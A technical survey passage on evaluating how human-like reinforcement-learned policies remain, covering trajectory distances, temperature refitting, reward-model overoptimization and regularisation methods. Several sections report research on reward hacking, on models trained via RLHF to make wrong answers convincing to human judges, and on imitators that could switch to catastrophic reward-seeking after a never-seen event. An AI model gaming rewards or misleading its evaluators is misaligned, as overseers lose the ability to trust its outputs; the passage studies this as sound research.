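Robotics researchers often compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of positions or actions. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* uses two distances. Dynamic time warping matches each point of one trajectory to a point of the other in order, and allows either to pause while the other moves on. If d is the distance between two points, the total cost of matching the first i points of one trajectory to the first j points of the other is

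D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

The distance between the two trajectories is the cost at the end of both. If a person moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and a robot through 0, 0, 1, 2, the distance is zero, because the method ignores the robot's pause. For the same reason, it would miss much of the rushing in the driving experiments. The second measure, the Wasserstein distance between the overall distributions of states or actions, ignores the order in which they occur.

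The paper averages the time-warping distance over all pairs of one agent trajectory and one human trajectory. This average can reward a lack of variety. Suppose that 60% of people take path A, 40% take path B, and the distance between the paths is 1. Two randomly chosen people are 0.48 apart on average, but an agent that always takes A is 0.4 from a random person on average, so it scores as more human than people do. The energy score described earlier does not have this flaw.

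The experiments use a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. The method, macro action quantisation (MAQ), cuts human demonstrations into short sequences of actions and learns a small codebook of typical ones. A reinforcement-learning policy then chooses from the codebook instead of controlling every joint directly. This restricts the policy to human-like movements without a penalty. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, finer codebook to form HiMAQ.

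Both papers rescale the distances so that 1 means as close to people as people are to each other, and 0 means as close as random movement. In both studies, people also watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and tried to pick out the human. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with the judgements of the 22 raters in the second study. SAC learns from reward alone, while IQL and RLPD also use demonstrations.

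| Agent | Similarity of states (time warping) | Success rate | Raters took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 11% | 24% |
| SAC | −0.50 | 19% | 18% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 13% |
| RLPD | 0.11 | 68% | 25% |
| MAQ with RLPD | 0.56 | 52% | 37% |
| HiMAQ with RLPD | 0.62 | 61% | 43% |
| HiMAQ with IQL | 0.67 | 68% | 38% |

SAC's negative score means that training for reward alone made the hand's movement less human-like than random motion. The codebooks greatly increased similarity to human movement, but they lowered RLPD's success rate while raising IQL's. IQL rarely succeeded on its own, so restricting it to useful human movements probably made the tasks easier to learn.

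Each similarity score compares an agent with only two or three human trajectories, because there are 25 demonstrations per task and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing.

### Human raters

The codebooks make agents look more human according to both raters and trajectory distances, but the two measures sometimes rank agents differently. IQL's trajectories are closer to people's than RLPD's are, yet raters took IQL for the human about half as often, perhaps because it failed to open the door. Raters also notice details that an average distance can hide. RLPD opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand, and one rater complained that the hand seemed to pass through the handle.

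If raters could not tell an agent from a person, they would choose it 50% of the time. HiMAQ's 43% is close to that, but Luqman and colleagues ranked 25 runs of each agent by success and human-likeness and drew the clips from the best five, so the clips do not show typical behaviour. They treated every agent the same way, which makes the ranking more reliable than the percentages, but even the ranking is uncertain near the top. Each rater judged 24 pairs. If the pairs were evenly spread, each agent received about 53 judgements and the standard error is nearly 7 points, so the difference between 43% for HiMAQ and 37% for MAQ could easily be due to chance.

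Sometimes raters are necessary because nobody can compute a likelihood. Motion-capture recordings show how a person's body moved but not the commands that would make a simulated body move the same way, so they contain no actions to score. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings to train a simulated humanoid. A second network learned to distinguish the policy's states from those of recorded people, and training rewarded the policy for states that this network classified as human.

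The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm trained from scratch on each task for reward alone. On 45 tasks defined by a reward, such as jumping or moving forward, the human-regularised policy averaged 61% of TD3's reward. But 50 raters who watched clips of both judged them about equally successful, and found the regularised policy more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On 50 tasks that required reaching a particular pose, the figures for human-likeness were 69% and 6%.

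Most of the extra reward that TD3 earned was therefore not visible to people watching the task. The reward functions did not fully specify what the researchers meant by jumping or moving forward, so TD3 could earn reward by moving in unnatural ways, and it did. The 39% gap overstates how much reward is lost by making a policy human-like, because the regularised policy also had to handle every task without further training, while TD3 could specialise in one at a time.

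## How to find out why the likelihood fell

In the invented card-game report, reinforcement learning lowered the policy's log-likelihood of the human demonstrations by 0.25 nats per decision. An evaluator would not worry much if the policy had only become overconfident, but would want to know if it had learned to cheat. The table lists five possible causes and a test for each.

| Cause | What happens to the policy | Test | Result that points to this cause |
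|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | It keeps its preferences but becomes more confident in them | Refit the temperature on half of the demonstrations and score the other half | Most of the loss disappears |
| Changed format or wording | It makes the same decisions but writes them differently | Split the loss by token | The loss is in tokens that do not affect the decision |
| Better strategies than people's | It stops making people's mistakes | Compare the rewards of demonstrations that gained and lost probability | Low-reward demonstrations lose the most |
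| Exploited proxy reward | It earns more reward without doing the task better | Use an independent measure of success | Reward rises while the independent measure stalls or falls |
| Forgetting | It predicts people worse even outside the task | Score unrelated human data | The unrelated data lose likelihood too |

Several causes can act at once. Sharpening can also affect the results of the other tests, so it makes sense to refit the temperature first, then repeat those tests with the refitted probabilities.

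### Refitting the temperature

A temperature T changes a policy's confidence without changing the order of its preferences:

π_T(a) = π(a)^(1/T) / Σ π(x)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on one half of the demonstrations, then uses it to score the other half. All the demonstrations by one person should go into the same half. For text, the formula applies to each token.

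Suppose again that people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, so that the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.673 nats. A policy that gives A 95% has a cross-entropy of 1.23 nats, but its top-1 accuracy is still 60%. Raising its temperature to about 7.3 returns its probabilities to 60/40 and its cross-entropy to 0.673. A policy with reversed preferences, at 40/60, has a cross-entropy of only 0.754 nats, but raising its temperature can't reduce that below 0.693, the value at 50/50.

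The first policy lost 0.56 nats but still ranks the options as people do, while the second lost only 0.08 nats but reverses that ranking. The larger fall is less harmful here, at least for a user who can change the temperature. At temperature 1, the first policy still chooses B far less often than people do.

Fitted temperatures as high as 7.3 do occur. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found best-fitting values from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. An extreme value means that the policy's confidence carries little information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to the confidence that a reinforcement-learned model stated in its answers to medical questions. This temperature compresses stated confidences from the range 0 to 1 into the range 0.38 to 0.62. Both papers calibrated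 models against correct answers rather than against the variety of human choices, but the calculation is the same.

The reference policy needs its own temperature, since it may be overconfident too. In the card game, suppose that fitting a temperature to each policy lowers the reference policy's cross-entropy from 1.21 to 1.20 nats and the trained policy's from 1.46 to 1.28. The gap shrinks from 0.25 nats to 0.08, so about two thirds of the drop in log-likelihood came from a change in confidence.

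The remaining third can come from uneven miscalibration rather than a change in preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single temperature assumes the policy is equally miscalibrated everywhere. Suppose people split 60/40 in half of the situations and 90/10 in the other half, and training moves the policy to 95/5 in the first half but leaves it at 90/10 in the second. The best single temperature, about 2.7, recovers only two thirds of the loss, although the policy never reversed a preference. Fitting one temperature for each type of situation would recover all of it. A temperature can also overfit the data used to choose it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) raises this risk for cases where the test data differ from the fitting data, so both sets should come from the same population.

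### Locating the loss by token

The change in a text's log-probability between two policies is a sum over its tokens:

change = Σ [ln π(aₜ | s, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − ln ρ(aₜ | s, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

An evaluator can therefore sort the tokens of the human demonstrations by how much likelihood each one lost, and read those that lost the most in context. The loss is often concentrated in a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. At more than 80% of token positions, and in some cases over 98%, the two models' distributions were nearly identical. The same token could be affected strongly in one context and not at all in another, so a list of affected words without their contexts is not enough.

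The next table shows invented results for the human fix to the program with the misplaced `.sort()` and the wrong power operator.

| Part of the human fix | Reference policy (nats) | Trained policy (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −0.2 | −3.9 | −3.7 |
| Lines copied from the buggy program | −9.0 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| The moved sort | −6.0 | −6.2 | −0.2 |
| The corrected operator | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
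| Total | −15.7 | −20.5 | −4.8 |

The trained policy predicts the repair itself as well as it did before training. Most of the fall in likelihood is in the first token, and the cause could be trivial. For instance, the policy may now begin with a sentence of explanation where people begin with code.

A loss at one token can also come from a change of strategy. Suppose the trained policy rewrites the whole program 95% of the time and makes a small edit 5% of the time. If the human fix is a small edit, it loses about 3 nats at the token where an edit and a rewrite first differ. After that token, the policy can tell from the text that this is an edit, and it predicts the rest well. The position of the loss therefore shows where the policy's choice differs from the person's, but gives little information about how different their finished programs would be.

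To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator can supply the human opening and let the policy continue. If the policy then writes the same kind of fix as before training, only the opening has changed. The evaluator should also read some of the policy's unprompted fixes to see whether it edits or rewrites. When people choose from a fixed list of options, the evaluator can get the answer directly from the earlier split into format, decision and wording.

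### Comparing the rewards of the demonstrations

If a policy has learned to avoid people's mistakes, its likelihood should change differently for successful and failed demonstrations. Under ideal training with a penalty, the log-probability of each demonstration changes by r(a)/β − ln Z, so demonstrations with more reward gain more or lose less. If people and the reference policy both succeed 60% of the time and the trained policy succeeds 90% of the time, each successful demonstration gains 0.41 nats and each failed one loses 1.39, for an average loss of 0.31 nats. A policy that loses 0.31 nats on successes and failures alike has the same average, but its likelihood fell for a different reason.

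The evaluator has to compare demonstrations from the same situation, or at least adjust for difficulty, because people earn less in hard situations and their actions there may be harder to predict for unrelated reasons. If each situation has only one demonstration, the evaluator can subtract the reference policy's average reward in that situation from the person's reward, and plot the change in log-probability against the difference. An upward slope fits the explanation that the policy has moved away from poor play. DouZero's accuracy at predicting experts fell while its points score kept rising, and this plot could show whether the moves it stopped predicting were the experts' weaker ones.

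The test cannot help when all the demonstrations earn the same reward, as screened bug fixes do. It can also give false reassurance when the reward is a proxy. If a policy has learned a trick that people don't use, the trick earns more proxy reward than human demonstrations, so the policy appears to have surpassed them.

### Checking the reward against an independent measure

Detecting an exploited proxy requires a second measure of success that played no part in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

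The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If D is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = D(c₁ − c₂D)

reinforcement learning: gain = D(k₁ − k₂ ln D)

The constants depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at D = c₁/(2c₂). With invented values of c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when the reverse KL is 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

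Reverse KL alone is not enough to detect exploitation of the proxy. The gold score peaked and then declined at a much larger KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Demonstration likelihood is no better for locating the peak, because it can fall both while the policy is really improving and while it is exploiting the proxy.

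Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the useful range. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons are available, and that a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with a reverse KL of K can then gain at most

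σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats. Moving further than 8.7 nats from the reference policy no longer raises the limit on true reward, and may lower the reward itself. Ten times as much data would add 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Nobody can measure p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for estimating how much extra data would help than for setting an exact limit.

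The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in DPO and related methods. It also appears when a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had that judge and a stronger model from another developer grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

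A gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation, since one judge may give higher scores overall. Yang, Guo and colleagues look for score curves that move in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge cannot produce. Errors in the stronger judge that change along with the policy could still produce such curves, so the researchers also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met. An evaluator who plots demonstration likelihood for the same checkpoints can see how much of its fall came after the stronger judge's score peaked. Exploitation is the more likely explanation for that part of the fall.

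### When people are not an independent measure

Human approval can be a poor second measure, because a reward that imitates people's judgements can share their blind spots. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved of more outputs after the training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

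| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of about 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, using 2.4 simple tests on average. The full set of tests measured success independently of the reward, whereas the human evaluators checked for the same things the reward measured. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than those of the starting model, which had learned from human solutions. This suggests a drift away from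 human code, though Wen and colleagues do not report the likelihood of human programs.

The story results are weaker evidence than they seem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. Training under those conditions can teach a policy to sound right, but not to be right. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. When the stories were cut again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling.

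In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues answer that many developers shorten their inputs, and that they themselves withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate judges with no time to check a long source. They defend the experiment as a model of poor supervision, but the paper had presented it as standard practice. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The experiments therefore show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot detect errors, but they do not establish how often this happens in ordinary training.

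### Correct solutions that become less likely

With a pass-or-fail reward, ideal training raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that real training can lower these probabilities instead. Before training three language models on mathematics problems, they sampled four solutions per problem from each model. These solutions, including the correct ones, became less likely as training went on.

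The fall across all the solutions was predictable. A model's own samples have a lower expected cross-entropy under that model than under any other, so any change to the model makes them less likely on average. The fall among correct solutions is more informative, because in theory they should have become more likely.

An example with three possible answers shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy gives 50% to a correct answer A, 10% to another correct answer B and 40% to a wrong answer C. The policy-gradient method changes the logit of each answer, the number from which the policy computes its probability, by

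step size × π(a) × [r(a) − average reward]

A and B are equally good, but A gets five times as large a push because the policy chooses it five times as often. B's probability rises slightly at first as C's falls. As C's probability shrinks, A's gains start to reduce B's probability.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After 10 steps of size 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
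| Ideal training | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The success rate rises from 60% to 94%, but the log-likelihood of a person's answer of B falls by 0.43 nats. Ideal training would have raised it by 0.51 nats. Refitting the temperature cannot fully correct this, because B started with a quarter of C's probability and now has slightly more than C.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a practical drawback. The share of problems that the models solved on the first attempt rose, but after about 300 training steps the share they solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the base model's. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 7% to 14%, while the share solved within many attempts fell from 68% to 59%.

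Part of the fall in likelihood came from a change of format. Before training, the Qwen models sometimes wrote code and sometimes reasoned in ordinary language, and training moved them towards ordinary language. Code had been more accurate on one of the four test sets, so a change of format can be harmful.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who found that reference answers usually became more likely under pass-or-fail rewards. But that paper scored short final answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues scored full worked solutions. A short answer gains likelihood from every correct route to it, while the likelihood of a full solution depends on the route it takes. Human bug fixes and essays are more like full solutions, so the finding by Nguyen and colleagues is probably the better guide to them, although a model wrote the solutions in that study.

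### Scoring unrelated human data

Training on one problem can also change a model's predictions on another, because both depend on the same parameters. For a small update on solution y to problem x, Nguyen and colleagues write the change for a different problem x′ and solution y′ as

change in ln π(y′ | x′) ≈ η A(x, y) [∇ ln π(y | x) · ∇ ln π(y′ | x′)]

Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, which is positive if the solution earned more reward than expected. The last factor is the dot product of two gradients. Making y more likely also makes y′ more likely if this product is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In the experiments, each update affected problems outside the training batch more as training went on, and increasingly lowered the likelihood of correct solutions to them.

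An evaluator can test for such side effects by scoring human data from outside the task before and after training. For a policy that repairs programs, these data could be news articles, letters or choices in psychology experiments. If the policy loses 0.03 nats per token on human bug fixes and nothing on the other data, the cause is specific to bug fixing. Similar losses on both suggest a general decline, like the higher perplexity on Wikipedia and news that Li and colleagues found in assistants.

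The evaluator should refit the temperature separately for the unrelated data, because a policy that has become overconfident everywhere would assign lower likelihood to that data too. Format can also interfere, since a chat model may predict a news article badly only because its template makes conversational text more probable. Brief fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues used, can help show whether the model has kept most of what it had learned.

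### Why a good score is weak evidence of safety

All these tests start from a fall in likelihood, but the likelihood may barely fall even when the policy is dangerous. Suppose a policy copies people perfectly in 99% of episodes and does something disastrous in the other 1%. Every human episode then has 0.99 times its former probability, so the log-likelihood falls by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, per episode. If other effects of training make the change vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, getting a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero would take nearly 10,000 independent episodes.

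Reverse KL would be too small to reveal the problem either. If the reference policy does the disastrous thing once in a million episodes, the trained policy's reverse KL is only 0.08 nats per episode, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats per text. Watching the policy act works much better. In 300 sampled episodes, there is a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, provided the simulation can trigger it and someone recognises it.

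*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem gets worse as policies become more capable. Developers want the policy to stay close to people, but the penalty keeps it close to a base policy that imitates people. Suppose the base policy gives a 1% probability to a disastrous action that no person would take, but otherwise matches people. KL(human ‖ base) is then only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the base has a reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ base), of zero, but its KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite.

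An imitator has good reason to leave some probability on such actions, because in a new kind of situation it has no record of what people do, and a careful imitator cannot rule much out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts people well, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward. Because the two programs differ only after that event, the imitator cannot use past data to distinguish them.

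The reverse KL added by following the second kind of program depends only on how much longer the program is. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, these programs have at least 2⁻²⁰ of the total weight, about one part in a million. Following them adds at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, to the policy's reverse KL, and this limit stays the same however long the policy then goes on seeking reward. More human data does not lower the weight of these programs until the event occurs. It only makes simple events that have never happened harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly. Demonstration likelihood would not reveal the switch if the event is missing from the recordings.

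One experiment tested part of the argument using the language model Mixtral as the base policy. The trained policy played a teacher, Mixtral played a student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. When the policy's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats over a 256-token transcript, or about 0.08 nats per token, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once silence was the pattern.

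With a KL budget of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. Imitating something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 takes a reverse KL of roughly 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data responds to a student with repeated silence. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL of an episode rather than the average per token.

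The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it does not test the claim about catastrophic reward-seeking. The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and it is unclear how closely real language models resemble it. The theory also requires a flawed reward and a policy capable enough to find the harmful way of maximising it.

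As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) is never larger than KL(policy ‖ imitator). Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model instead, and its policies did better without a KL penalty than with one.

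In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objects that staying close to human behaviour only works until someone wants the system to do what people cannot. Another argues that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since winning a chess game is good even if no person would have played the moves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this, and say their method aims for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance. The chess example also assumes a reward that covers everything that matters, while their argument is about rewards that leave something out.

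A third commenter suggests measuring KL at several scales, for example on summaries of a transcript as well as on its tokens. A summary saying that the teacher ignored the student throughout would look strange even if each silent turn were easy to predict from the one before. A reply in another forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, likewise says that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans. The third commenter notes that someone would still have to test whether harmful policies lead to less probable summaries than useful policies do.

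## Training for reward while staying close to human demonstrations

Developers can change the training objective to limit how far the likelihood of human demonstrations falls. In the table, r is the task reward, ρ the reference policy, b a base model and c a policy cloned from b. E_π averages over the policy's own outputs and E_human over demonstrations. D is a second network's estimate of the probability that an output came from a person, based on features φ of that output.

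| Method | What training maximises | What it keeps close |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL penalty | E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) | The policy's outputs to what the reference would produce |
| Likelihood term | E_π[r] + γ E_human[ln π] | The policy's probabilities to what people did |
| Reward matching | −E_π[(r − r_human)²] | The policy's reward to the demonstrators' reward |
| Reward from a cloned policy | E_π[ln(c/b)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) | The policy's outputs to those that cloning made more likely |
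| Discriminator | E_π[r × D(φ)] | Features of successful outputs to features of demonstrations |

Only the likelihood term directly optimizes the likelihood of human demonstrations. The other methods may preserve it as a side effect, but few experiments measure this.

### Adding a likelihood term

The reverse-KL penalty is the usual choice, and piKL-Hedge uses it during search, but it does not limit the forward KL. A likelihood term does. Because the entropy of human behaviour is fixed, adding γ times the average of ln π over human actions to the reward is the same as penalising the forward KL with weight γ. For a single situation, setting the derivative to zero gives

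π(a) = γ h(a) / (α − r(a))

where h(a) is the share of people who take action a, and the constant α makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under this formula, an action's probability shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to its shortfall in reward. Under a reverse-KL penalty it shrinks exponentially.

Suppose actions A, B and C earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy matches human behavior exactly. The table compares the two methods at the same average reward.

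| | A | B | C | Average reward | Change in demonstration likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | – |
| Reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 53.6% | 43.5% | 2.9% | 1.51 | −0.72 |
| Likelihood term, γ = 0.59 | 59.1% | 32.4% | 8.5% | 1.51 | −0.57 |

No policy with an average reward of 1.51 can score above −0.57, because its objective value would then exceed the optimum. This guarantee assumes that training uses the whole human distribution. Real data often contain only one demonstration per situation, and a network can raise the likelihood term by memorising it, so developers still need held-out demonstrations.

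OpenAI used a term of this kind to train InstructGPT, but with pretraining text in place of demonstrations:

E_π[r − β ln(π/ρ)] + γ E_pretraining[ln π]

The term was meant to recover abilities that reinforcement learning had weakened. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 35.3 on DROP, a reading test. The score fell to 27.8 after reinforcement learning without the term, but only to 33.3 with it. For translation from French, the score fell from 39.9 to 26.6 without the term and to 36.8 with it. In a smaller model, strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding the term did not restore the reading scores, even at a β of 2, a hundred times the default, and greatly reduced the reward.

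The term also needs enough data. In early runs the log-probability of pretraining text often kept falling, so OpenAI doubled the amount in the mix. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the term. But pretraining text mainly preserves a model's ability to predict web text. A developer who wants to preserve its ability to predict labelers' answers has to include those answers in the term.

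*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that penalises the forward KL from the original model on earlier data, much as spiced self-play does with a cloned driver. The paper argues that a large enough model can learn a new task without changing its predictions on old data, and in its experiments replaying old data reduced forgetting. This is encouraging for text unrelated to the new task, such as news articles. But in the situations where the policy acts, putting more probability on high-reward actions leaves less for the other actions that humans take, and a larger model can't avoid this.

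### Likelihood as a reward

A developer can also use the likelihood of a demonstration as the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded a model's reasoning trace z by ln π(a | s, z), the log-probability of the reference answer a after that trace. One part of the gradient makes traces more probable if they lead to the reference answer, and the other is ordinary behavioural cloning of the answer given the trace.

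Related methods leave out the logarithm. RLPR, for example, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and subtracts the average obtained without a reasoning trace, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to a reward based on probability, but 2.3 to one based on log-probability. The logarithm therefore does more to keep the policy from making an answer very unlikely. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards each step for its similarity to an expert's step, without using probabilities.

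Rewarding the policy's outputs for being likely under a frozen model works differently, as SPACeR's likelihood reward showed in driving. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added this kind of bonus to answers that passed automatic checks. The answers' average log-likelihood under the reference model rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, but their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition, which is easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% before training to 18%.

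### Matching the demonstrators' reward

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem when they rewarded Llama 2 for writing continuations of Wikipedia passages that a frozen copy of the model found likely. The policy's text became far more predictable than human text, and repetitive. They then changed the reward to

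−[r(s, a) − r(s, a_human)]²

where a_human is the recorded continuation of the same passage. The policy now earned most by being as predictable as the human text. Its average log-likelihood came within 1% of the human level, and stayed there in texts much longer than those in training.

The method, reward calibration from demonstrations, works with any reward that can score a demonstration. It has some theoretical support, because under ideal training with a reverse-KL penalty, demonstration likelihood peaks when the policy earns as much reward as the demonstrators. But a policy can match their reward without acting as they do. If people's rewards in a situation have variance v, a perfect copy of them scores −2v on average, because its own variance adds to theirs. A policy that always earns their average reward scores −v, so the objective favours policies whose rewards vary less than people's.

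In one experiment, Rita and colleagues trained Llama 2 to continue positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the reward was almost perfect, but a language model judge rated the reviews' naturalness close to zero. With the penalty, the ratings were best at β = 0.1, but the reward distribution was closest to that of human reviews at β = 0.3. Reward calibration matched the human rewards without a search over β.

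For summaries, the demonstrations were generated texts that annotators had preferred, so they are only indirectly human. The table shows the average reward-model score and length.

| Policy | Reward-model score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.03 | 44 |
| Reward maximised without a penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| Reward matched | 4.17 | 138 |
| Reward and length both matched | 4.23 | 39 |
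| Reward maximised with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |

Matching the reward alone produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Matching length as a second reward fixed this, but a developer has to notice each such difference and find a way to score it. The method also lowered the reward by about 1.5 points for no visible benefit, since the judge already rated the unpenalised summaries as successful and more natural than the demonstrations. Because it preferred them to the demonstrations on naturalness, its ratings are poor evidence of how closely summaries resemble the demonstrations.

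The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it gives the policy no incentive to earn more reward than the demonstrators did. It therefore suits tasks with unreliable rewards better than tasks with reliable ones, such as chess or code checked by unit tests. A policy trained to match people's results on unit tests would learn to fail the tests that people failed.

### Self-Rewarding PPO

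*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward from the effect of behavioural cloning. A base model *b* is trained to imitate demonstrations, which produces a policy *c*. Each output *a* then receives the reward ln [*c*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)], which is positive if cloning made the output more likely. Repetitive text is likely under both models, so subtracting the base model's log-probability should also remove much of its advantage. Training then continues with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a KL penalty.

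If the reference policy in the penalty is c, the ideal result is proportional to

c(a) × [c(a)/b(a)]^(1/β)

which goes further in the direction that cloning took. Suppose that the base model chooses between A and B 50/50, and that the clone has learned the human split of 60/40. The ideal policy is then 77/23 at β = 0.5 and 92/8 at β = 0.2, the two values in the experiments. It loses 0.07 and 0.38 nats of demonstration likelihood respectively. With the base model as the reference and β = 1, the ideal policy is the clone itself. In theory, then, the reward contains no more information about people than the clone does.

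The practical gain comes from training on the policy's own outputs and on prompts without demonstrations. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained a model by behavioural cloning on 326,000 instruction examples, then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset. In some runs, they also cloned 9,000 answers written by GPT-4 before starting PPO. The table shows scores on tests of instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and conversation (AlpacaEval, a win rate with and without length correction).

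| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval, corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cloned | 42.5 | 46.5 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
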